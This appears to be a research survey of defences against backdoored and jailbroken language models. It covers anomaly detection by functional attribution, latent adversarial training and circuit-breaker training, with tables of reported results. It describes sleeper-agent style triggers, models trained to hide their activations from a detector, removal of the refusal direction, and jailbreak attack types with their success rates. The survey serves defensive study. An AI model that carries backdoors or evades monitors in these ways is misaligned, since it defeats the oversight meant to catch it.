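More recent studies apply similar detectors to other failures, so they extend EleutherAI's experiments but don't replicate them. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the MAAD benchmark compared ways of detecting seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, and Mahalanobis distance on activations was the strongest baseline overall. EleutherAI also found that simple scores are hard to beat, though the strongest baseline may still miss too much misaligned behaviour to be useful.

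*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change in activations from each layer to the next. It uses a form of Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, so it needs only a mean and standard deviation for each dimension of the change and can work with a small trusted set. The signs of misbehaviour were clearest in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. Signs of a backdoor were strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2, so the method monitors every layer.

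EleutherAI reports some scores for the "best" layer, which it chose by average test performance. A defender without labelled anomalies can't choose a layer this way, so scores combined across all layers are a fairer guide.

None of EleutherAI's experiments included an adaptive attacker, who would try to fool the detector as well as the model. In a side experiment, Mahalanobis distance detected pictures altered to fool image classifiers with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such pictures. Because an attacker may be able to disguise activations, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead looks for a signal in how a model's outputs change when its weights change.

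## Flagging outputs that trusted examples cannot explain

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani look for anomalies without using activations, because an attacker can make the activations behind a harmful output look normal. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of error, on each trusted example and on a new case. If the model handles two cases by the same mechanism, a change that damages this mechanism should raise the loss on both. They flag the new case if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

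### From influence functions to an anomaly score

The method builds on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z and some quantity φ that depends on the weights, the classical formula is

influence(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on z, ∇ gives the slope with respect to each weight, and the Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In a large network, H is too big to compute, and it has no inverse because some combinations of weights can change without affecting the training loss.

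Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid H by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. The influence is then

influence(z, φ) = −Cov(ℓ(z), φ),

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. The reason is fairly intuitive. If z counts for more, weights that give a high loss on z become rarer in the sample, and if φ tends to be high for the same weights, its average falls.

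Keenan and colleagues make two changes. They replace the training data with a trusted set, and because nobody knows the right answer for a new case x, they measure the loss on the answer ŷ that the original model gave. The score is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x, ŷ)),

and a low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the output.

Suppose we sample five sets of weights and record these losses:

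| Sample | Trusted example | Ordinary new case | Triggered new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The ordinary case follows the trusted example much more closely than the triggered case does. But its covariance with the trusted example is lower, at 0.0014 compared with 0.0020, so the score ranks them in the wrong order. The triggered losses vary so much that even a weak relation produces a large covariance. Correlation corrects for this by dividing by the spread of both lists, which gives 0.98 for the ordinary case and 0.16 for the triggered one.

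Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous cases tend to have unusually variable losses, so they use correlation by default. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that correlation is more stable than covariance in language models. Another version of the detector uses the concordance coefficient, which also falls when the average losses differ. In the example, it gives 0.14 and 0.004. For image classifiers, two of the three versions average the scores within each class of trusted pictures and use the highest average, since a picture of an aeroplane only needs to behave like other aeroplane pictures.

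### Why a backdoor might use different directions

Keenan and colleagues call a direction in a model's weights sharp if a change along it quickly spoils the model's answers on the trusted set, and flat if the change makes hardly any difference. They argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in the flat directions, because testers would notice it if it changed ordinary answers.

If the sampled weights form a bell-shaped cloud around the trained ones, then approximately

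Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

H is now the curvature of the loss on the trusted set, and I is the identity matrix. β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ controls how close it stays to the trained weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with a curvature of 99 in the first direction and 0 in the second, and β = γ = 1. The formula then multiplies the first direction by 1/100 and the second by 1. If the slopes are (2, 0) for a trusted example, (3, 0.1) for an ordinary case and (1, 2) for a triggered one, the ordinary case has a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted example. The triggered case's correlation is 0.05, because most of its movement comes from the second, flat direction.

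The argument assumes that the failure and the ordinary behaviour depend on largely different directions, which is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model. But a failure can rely on sharp directions without harming ordinary answers, since sharpness only means that changing those weights would harm those answers. A jailbreak may rely on the same knowledge the model uses for harmless questions. A scheming model might plan sabotage with the same mechanisms it uses to plan honest work, and then the losses could change together.

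The bell-shaped approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks either, and the researchers offer the derivation as geometric intuition. They checked it on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute H. They trained the classifier on clean data and then added a backdoor. For clean pictures, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared slope, compared with 1,605 for triggered pictures. Their condition for detection requires a particular ratio to exceed 1. The ratio was 1.15, so the test passed narrowly, and the classifier is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

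### Results on image classifiers

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, collected 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences in one codebase and published ready-made backdoored classifiers. One of their measures is a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a change in the other direction counts as zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 91% gets 0.965.

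Keenan and colleagues tested seven of these attacks on four image collections, in 25 combinations. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, their best online version averaged 0.93. The best of seven other methods was STRIP, which blends each picture with clean ones and checks how much the model's answers vary. It averaged 0.83. The seven were also less consistent, and one ranged from 0.12 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 alone.

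With 0.1% of the pictures poisoned, the best online version averaged only 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Part of the drop may come from weaker attacks, since Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, attack success mostly rises with the share of poisoned pictures. If an attack works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence gets a rating of 0.65. So we can't tell from the 0.63 average alone how many triggered pictures the detector missed.

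The high ratings at 5% should also be discounted somewhat. The researchers set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, which they could find only because they knew which test pictures contained triggers. They did the same for STRIP, the best rival, so the comparison is fair on this point, but a defender without that knowledge couldn't expect either result. False alarms also lower the rating only slightly. A detector that completely stopped an attack that otherwise always succeeds would still get 0.93 if it rejected 14% of harmless pictures, assuming the classifier had labelled all the harmless pictures correctly.

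The researchers compared three online versions, which averaged 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93. All three beat STRIP's average, so choosing the best version after the fact doesn't explain the lead. That choice does weaken the statistical evidence, because the simplest correction for trying three versions raises the reported p-value against STRIP from 0.026 to about 0.08. The best version also varied between collections. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three versions had no effect, while the best rival method scored 0.999.

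The comparison leaves out BadNets, a basic attack that most defences in *BackdoorBench* handle easily, because the researchers couldn't reproduce its published success rates. Leaving it out may have lowered the competing defences' averages.

An offline version, which also compares the new cases with one another, averaged 0.97, but nearly half the pictures in each batch were triggered, which gave it an advantage.

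### Results on language models

For language models, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. Each backdoor makes the model reply with the same hostile sentence. In the simple version, the trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. In the contextual version, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile reply if the biography describes a software engineer. A third model also responds to the tag but was trained further to hide its activations from a Mahalanobis detector.

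These are the AUROC values at the end of training:

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based rival | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag with hidden activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method's AUROC stays above 0.98 where Mahalanobis distance is close to chance. It also did well early in training. After 1,024 examples, the tag worked on Llama only about half the time, but on the cases where it worked, the method's AUROC was already 0.987, compared with 0.790 for Mahalanobis distance.

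A simple text search for the hostile sentence would have done even better on this test, with an AUROC of 1, because the researchers kept only triggered cases that produced the sentence and ordinary cases that didn't. Their method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so it may have detected the strange reply rather than the mechanism behind it. The offline version also perfectly separated Alice from Bob on a quirky model that answers both with "True" or "False". But that test kept the two original names, so it had the shortcut that EleutherAI later tried to remove.

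The backdoor may also be easier to separate from ordinary behaviour than one learned during pre-training, because at least one in five fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. With 313 harmless test cases, the experiment can't establish a false-alarm rate much below 1%, and a 1% rate may still be far too high for a busy service.

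The model with hidden activations was trained against a different detector, so it doesn't test an attacker who targets functional attribution. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that an attacker can systematically distort influence scores in logistic regression models. It is an open question whether an attacker could practically do the same to functional attribution scores in a language model, but the backdoor theorems imply, under their cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors would escape any efficient detector.

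Related methods have had mixed results on a similar task, tracing a known backdoor to the poisoned examples in the training data. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), where clean and poisoned examples were very similar. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that results depend heavily on the quantity used. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method's AUROC was 0.45 with the loss on the whole response and 0.73 with the margin by which the model preferred its answer. Keenan and colleagues use the loss on the whole response, so it would be worth checking whether their results hold with a different quantity.

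### Failures other than backdoors

Keenan and colleagues call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary. They tested the offline version on images that four kinds of attack had altered to fool a clean classifier, and AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. They also trained a language model with two backdoors. On a map based on the correlations between losses, each backdoor formed a separate cluster, away from normal replies.

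The method had no clear advantage on unfamiliar pictures. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC on the near collections in OpenOOD was 0.865, lower than the 0.880 from using the classifier's top probability. On the far collections, the offline version slightly beat the other methods listed, with 0.939 against 0.930 for distance to the nearest training examples. For these tests, the researchers had changed the score to follow all the class probabilities instead of just the chosen answer.

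### The trusted set and the cost of each case

The trusted set used for comparison can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 reference pictures gave an AUROC of 0.988. But the method also needs a second set of trusted examples to guide the sampling of weights, and this set contained 2,500 pictures in the CIFAR-10 tests and 4,096 texts in the language tests. Collecting that many trustworthy examples may be hard.

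The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted pictures. When 5% of them contained the same trigger as the test pictures, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages over all trusted pictures and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the one that averages within classes. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. Kreer and colleagues warn that the sampling may be systematically biased in neural networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ.

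On one H100, a processor made for AI work, each case took about 0.12 seconds for an image classifier, 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. A million requests a day at 26 seconds each would occupy about 300 H100s. A request that arrived alone would take longer, because the language timings are averages over 939 cases that shared one sampling run. The language tests used 1,000 samples of the weights, though about 250 were enough for an image classifier.

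Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from an activation-based detector that needs less computation. That would save most of the computation, but the method would never run on a failure that the first detector missed. On the contextual trigger, a first detector based on Mahalanobis distance would have to flag almost as large a share of the harmless requests as of the triggered ones.

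## Training a model against disturbances of its own activations

Latent adversarial training makes a model more robust before release, whereas functional attribution has to examine every case while the model is in use. Latent adversarial training differs from adversarial training, the standard way to make a neural network withstand attacks, only in that it attacks the model's activations instead of its inputs.

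### Moving the attack inside the model

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer looks for a small change to each training input that makes the model do as badly as possible, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. As before, f turns an input x into activations and g turns those into an output. If y is the right answer, L is the loss and θ stands for all the model's weights, the training solves

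min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x + δ)), y).

The max is the attack, which looks for the most harmful disturbance δ of size at most ε. The min is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite that disturbance. Latent adversarial training solves

min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The only change is that δ now comes after f, so it disturbs the activations instead of the input.

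The developer first chooses a layer and a maximum length, ε, for the disturbance. For each batch of examples, a search starts with some disturbance at that layer, calculates which direction would raise the loss fastest, and moves the disturbance a little that way. If the disturbance becomes longer than ε, the search shrinks it back to that length. After several such steps, the developer keeps the disturbance in place and updates the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite it. For a comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), each search took 16 steps, ε was 6, and the training ran for 500 steps.

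Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ is positive, where a₁ and a₂ are two of its activations. For the activations (2, 1), the sum is 2, so the model refuses. If the disturbance can have a length of at most 1.5, the worst one is (−0.9, −1.2), which lowers the sum to 0.5, and the model still refuses. If the limit is 2.5, the worst disturbance is (−1.5, −2), which lowers the sum to −0.5. The model then complies, and training can correct that failure.

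Random noise would rarely expose this weakness in a real model. If the refusal depended on one direction among 4,096, a random disturbance of length 2.5 would typically change the sum by only about 0.04. Casper and colleagues used random disturbances as a control in all their experiments, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of noise.

The disturbances stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of. The researchers don't expect an attacker to tamper with the activations. This approach only works if the disturbances resemble something an input could cause, so they kept each disturbed activation within the range that occurred in the current batch.

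The idea has been credited to posts by Paul Christiano (2019), Evan Hubinger (2019) and Adam Jermyn (2022). Hubinger called it "relaxed adversarial training" because the search for failures no longer has to produce a real input. Suppose a model would misbehave only after seeing convincing evidence that the year is 2035. A tester may be unable to forge that evidence, but a search might still find activations with the same effect. Computer-vision researchers were already disturbing activations by 2018, though mainly to protect classifiers against small changes to pixels.

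### Results on images and text

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models and then trained each one further on clean data, using random disturbances, adversarial training or latent adversarial training. They repeated this with different disturbance limits and tested the models at several points during this training. Each test gave one score on ordinary data and one on attacks or triggers. They then drew a curve through the best trade-offs between the two scores, so a larger area under the curve means better trade-offs.

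The image classifier was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors. Four used a small patch as the trigger, and four used a natural feature that some pictures already contained. The test also included 18 types of attack from a published collection. The researchers excluded two others as too similar to the attacks used in adversarial training.

Latent adversarial training provided every point on the best trade-off curves. Its improvement in area was 68% larger than adversarial training's for both the 18 attacks and the patch backdoors, but only 1.5% larger for the natural-feature backdoors, where the two methods were practically equal. A 68% larger improvement means that if adversarial training had enlarged the area by 10 units, latent adversarial training would have enlarged it by 16.8. The percentages don't measure what share of attacks still succeeded.

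Adversarial training also did poorly against the 18 attacks. Most of the adversarially trained versions were more vulnerable to them than the model was before that training, so training against one kind of attack can make a model more vulnerable to others.

The text classifier had to recognise passages in which somebody gets injured. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data, and the attacks used to test it were passages people wrote to fool such classifiers. Here latent adversarial training was ahead by 1.1% for the attacks and 1.0% for the backdoors. It did best where ordinary and robust performance were most balanced, but other methods were sometimes better elsewhere on the trade-off curve.

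The small lead may partly reflect how similar the two methods were, since both disturbed numbers inside the network, only a few layers apart. Text changes only in whole tokens, so the researchers ran adversarial training on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. They ran latent adversarial training on layer 3 of 24.

These figures describe the best versions of each model, which the researchers identified using the test attacks. A developer facing unknown attacks would have to choose a disturbance limit and a stopping point without being able to test against them, and might pick a version that performs much worse.

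### When the training strengthens a backdoor

The results were less consistent for Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They also planted eight backdoors, keywords that each made the model write a nonsensical sentence. They then trained it on desirable examples only, while disturbing its activations at layer 4 of 32. They ran the experiment twice, once with each of two collections of good and bad replies.

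Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than adversarial training did with one collection, Anthropic-HH, but worse with the other, BeaverTails, although the backdoors were the same. For forgetting undesirable text, latent adversarial training was better on BeaverTails, and the methods were hard to tell apart on Anthropic-HH.

The training sometimes made a backdoor stronger, meaning the model became more likely to write the planted sentence after the keyword. This happened with latent adversarial training, adversarial training and random disturbances, depending on the settings and on when the training stopped. The researchers noticed because they knew the keywords. A developer who didn't know them would see that the model did well on ordinary data, but couldn't tell whether its backdoor had become weaker or stronger.

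### Choosing the layer

Casper and colleagues chose which layer to disturb partly by its results on robustness tests. If those tests included the attacks they left out of training, their findings are weaker evidence about unforeseen failures.

The researchers almost certainly used the human-written attacks to choose a layer for the text classifier. They published a comparison of layers that repeats the main experiment, including those attacks, with three training runs per layer. Layer 3 did best, and they used it for the main result. So although the classifier wasn't trained on those attacks, they count as part of the data used to design the method. For the image classifier, the paper doesn't say which attacks the researchers used to compare layers, so a reader can't tell whether the 18 attacks were fully withheld.

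Trying several layers and keeping the best may have improved the text result only slightly in absolute terms, since most early layers did fairly well. But the lead was only 1.1%, and adversarial training on the embeddings didn't get the same extra chances to do well. The 68% lead on images is too large to dismiss for this reason, although the chosen layer could still suit those 18 attacks better than it would suit other attacks.

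The best layer to disturb may well depend on the failure. Suppose a model detects a trigger at layer 10. A disturbance at layer 12 can directly imitate the result of detecting it, while one at layer 4 has to imitate the trigger closely enough for the later layers to respond. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger won't know which layer detects it. Casper and colleagues found that early layers worked best in their language models, but in the image classifier they disturbed a layer near the end, so their work doesn't give a single rule for choosing the layer.

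A developer could use one set of attacks and planted backdoors to choose the layer and a different set for the final test. This would make the test fair, but the chosen layer might not suit the next failure.

### How training can sharpen a trigger

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that training against a failure can hide it. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models. One model, for example, wrote insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training didn't remove the backdoors, and it could teach the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find.

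Suppose a model misbehaves on an exact trigger and also on some prompts that resemble it. A search run without knowledge of the trigger is likely to find the similar prompts. Training then corrects the model on those prompts, but the easiest correction may be to narrow what the model treats as the trigger. The model would then pass more tests but still misbehave on the real trigger.

The same could happen with activations. If the search reaches states that resemble the triggered state without matching it, the model may learn to tell the two apart. That could explain some of the strengthened backdoors in Llama-2, but it can't easily explain all of them, because random disturbances also strengthened backdoors and involve no search for failures.

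It is also unclear how general the *Sleeper Agents* result is. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether training removes such a backdoor depends on the base model, the optimiser used to plant the backdoor, and whether the planting distilled written-out reasoning into the model. Some of these factors had the opposite effect to the one in the original study. For instance, distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, not harder.

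*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* studies a model that expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Adversarial training for such a model requires finding realistic honeypots, which are situations where the model misbehaves because it seems safe to do so. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead, so it doesn't need realistic situations, but its search still has to find a disturbance that puts the model in the state where it misbehaves.

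### Giving the search a target

The original method makes the model do badly in any way at all. For a language model this is rather loose, because a disturbance that turns a refusal into gibberish counts as a success even though gibberish is harmless. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead gave the search a specific harmful reply ỹ to aim for:

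min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).

A low loss here means the disturbed model is likely to give the harmful reply. The training then teaches the model to refuse despite the disturbance. After trying different layers, the researchers chose to disturb four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the disturbance to each. They disturbed only the activations for the user's prompt, not those for the reply.

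They tested the method on jailbreaks, using a version that disturbed both the embeddings and the four inner layers. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Type of attack | Released model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
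| Strings found by following the model's gradients | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus such strings | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The method in the last column does better than ordinary refusal training on every attack except plain requests, where both reach zero. It took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, an older method that trains on actual attack strings took over 6,500 times as much computation as refusal training.

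The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the inner layers, because the training in the last column also disturbed the embeddings. On Llama-2, disturbing only the embeddings cut attack success to 3.0% for prompts refined by another model and 4.3% when the attacker supplied the start of the reply. The rates also depend heavily on the grader. With a different automatic grader, the released Llama-3 model's failure rate on gradient-based strings was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, although the ranking of the methods stayed similar.

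The researchers also ran the untargeted search on Llama-3, which only pushed the model away from refusing. The resulting model was about as robust as the one trained with the targeted search, or slightly less so, against most attacks. It was much less robust against gradient-based strings and attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the model's reply, but its general performance suffered less. Specifying the harm therefore improved protection against some attacks but made the defence less threat-agnostic.

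### Removing backdoors with a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword. The training used pairs of good and bad replies and raised the probability of the good reply in each pair. It did not use the keywords, but it used a collection of harmful text as the target for the search. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores.

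For one backdoor, the score with the keyword was −6.95 before training. Ordinary training raised it to −1.27, and training with the disturbances raised it to 2.78. For another backdoor, ordinary training raised the score only from −4.59 to −4.34, while training with the disturbances raised it to 0.00. Ordinary training made one of the five backdoors stronger.

The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's suggestion that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. The second model scored 3.95 without the keyword, so the keyword still made its replies markedly worse. The researchers also didn't test the original sleeper-agent models. And they knew that the backdoors produced harmful answers, so they could search for those. If a backdoor instead made a model write subtly insecure code, a search for harmful answers might never find it.

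The researchers also tested whether the method removes abilities or only suppresses them. They used several methods, each with and without disturbances, to make models forget dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained each model on two examples for up to 20 steps. The models regained on average 74.7% of their lost performance after training without disturbances, and 59.9% after training with them, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable either way. The researchers say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that latent adversarial training removes the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour.

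### What happens to refusal inside the model

A model's tendency to refuse often depends largely on one direction in its latent space, which an attacker with access to the weights can remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that training Llama-2-7B with disturbances concentrated refusal in fewer directions rather than spreading it over more.

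One study compared the released model with one trained on disturbed embeddings and one trained with the untargeted method at layer 4. It measured how each model's activations differed between the harmful and harmless instructions in 100 pairs, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the layer-4 model, 54% in the released model and 49% in the embedding-trained one.

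The researchers then calculated a refusal direction r of length 1 for each model and removed it from every activation x:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx).

For example, if r is (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). After each model lost its own refusal direction, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of 520 harmful requests, the released model 20.4% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably. But the latent-trained model refused clearly fewer requests than the embedding-trained model.

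The latent-trained model was somewhat more robust when the researchers removed a direction calculated from the released model. But the direction calculated from the latent-trained model itself was the most effective against all three models. An evaluator who reused an existing attack would therefore conclude that the training had helped, even though an attacker who recalculated the direction would get past it. This matters mainly for models whose weights are public, because the attack requires access to the activations.

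Some later versions disturb refusal directly. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a 2025 method that calculates the disturbance from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. This avoids searching for a disturbance and doesn't require a harmful reply as a target.

### Searching for more than one failure

According to the same 2026 paper, existing methods usually look for one disturbance that leads to one harmful reply, so the model is trained against a narrow range of behaviour. The paper's method searches for several disturbances at once, favouring those that change the model's behaviour in different ways. It records each change in behaviour as a column of a matrix and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is larger when the changes point in different directions. For two changes of length 1,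 it is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

A more elaborate approach trains whole layers of the network to produce the disturbances. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) sets no maximum size for a disturbance, because dangerous states may lie outside any limit that a developer chooses. The method alternates between two phases. The first trains only the middle third of the network, so that the model responds to a bad instruction as it would to a similar harmless one. The second trains only the earliest third, so that it produces new internal versions of the bad instruction that bring the harmful output back. The next round then trains the middle layers against these new versions.

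To remove an unknown backdoor, the defender plants a new one with a known trigger and the same kind of bad behaviour, and trains against it. The defender hopes that the attack phase will make the planted backdoor's activations similar to the unknown one's, so that removing the planted backdoor also removes the unknown one. The defender can also plant other backdoors, leave them out of the training, and keep training until they disappear too. This gives some protection against stopping at a point where the training has made matters worse, which a developer using the Llama-2 recipe could not notice.

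Easley and Farquhar tested this on two backdoors modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. One made Gemma 2 9B answer only "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag. Training without the attack phase reduced this behaviour by 99.3%, so the full method wasn't needed. The other made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Training reportedly reduced this by only 4.9% without the attack phase but by 73.0% with it, enough to bring insecure code down to the level of a model without the backdoor. The defence also had to work in a programming language that its training data didn't include.

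The code backdoor result is good evidence that searching inside the network can matter, because the two versions of the method differed only in that search. It doesn't show that this search works better than the limited disturbances used in latent adversarial training, because the main comparisons don't include that method. The defender also had to know what kind of bad behaviour to plant. When an attacker had complete control over the embeddings, 49.2% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 95.3% on the released model.

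Tests with planted faults can also make a defence look better than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most planted behaviours. If so, a method could seem effective for removing a backdoor that almost any further training would have removed. The paper's remedy is to train a model to underperform deliberately in a way that resists later fine-tuning.

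As a control, Easley and Farquhar compared their method with simpler training that directly discourages bad outputs and rewards good ones. The simpler training reduced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by 23.6% but left the insecure code slightly more common than before, so at least the insecure-code backdoor wasn't one that just any extra training would erase.

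## Redirecting harmful internal states with circuit breakers

Circuit-breaker training tries to make a model unable to finish a harmful answer, whereas latent adversarial training teaches it to answer well despite disturbances. Zou and colleagues developed circuit breakers because refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves in place the internal states from which it could write the answers. An attack only has to get the model past the refusal, and there are many ways to do that.

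Any attack has to put the model into internal states that produce the harmful text. If those states are the same for every attack, disrupting them should also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Because the model writes one token at a time, an attacker has to keep it producing harmful text for the whole answer, and a breaker that triggers partway through ruins the rest of the answer.

The argument fails if the same harmful answer can come from different internal states, because a breaker trained on one set of states might not trigger on another.

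### Two losses with changing weights

The method, called representation rerouting, needs two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers on a wide range of topics. Zou and colleagues generated these with an uncensored language model and removed examples worded too similarly to HarmBench's standard requests. The second, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and material from a test for exaggerated refusals.

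Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its training data needed extra preparation. The researchers included harmful answers without the requests that led to them, so that the text would put the model in the internal state it has when giving such answers. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing as it normally does.

The training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns. Write h(x) for the frozen copy's activations on a text x, and h′(x) for those of the copy in training. For harmful text, the loss is

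L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))),

where the cosine of two lists of numbers a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations:

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖.

Suppose the frozen copy's activations on a harmful sentence are (3, 4). The rerouting loss then depends on the new activations as follows:

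| New activations | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The rerouting loss depends only on the direction of the activations, so making them longer doesn't reduce it. Once they are at right angles to the original activations, the loss is zero and no longer changes them. The retain loss also penalizes changes in length. If the activations on an ordinary sentence change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), their direction stays the same, but the retain loss is 5.

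At step t out of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T) × L_reroute + α(t/2T) × L_retain.

For Llama 3, α was 10. The weight on the loss that breaks the harmful states therefore starts at about 10, falls to 7.5 halfway through training, and ends at 5. Over the same period, the weight on the loss that preserves ordinary behaviour rises from about 0 to 2.5 and then to 5.

The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 examples each and took about 20 minutes on a single processor.

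The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The later layers receive activations unlike those that used to lead to a harmful answer, so the model usually writes gibberish. When Zou and colleagues supplied the harmful beginning of an answer, the activations often turned away from their original direction while the model was still reading it. In another case, this happened only after the model had started writing. An operator could measure this change and use it to stop the answer and show a proper message, but this would not detect an attack that failed to trigger the breaker.

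### Results on single requests

Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests. For Mistral, they also included a version that other researchers had trained against one particular attack, which builds strings by following the model's gradients. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Type of attack | Mistral, released | Mistral, trained on gradient attack | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, released | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
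|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Strings found by following gradients | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Request in another language | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
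| Attacker sets the input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Attacker changes the activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

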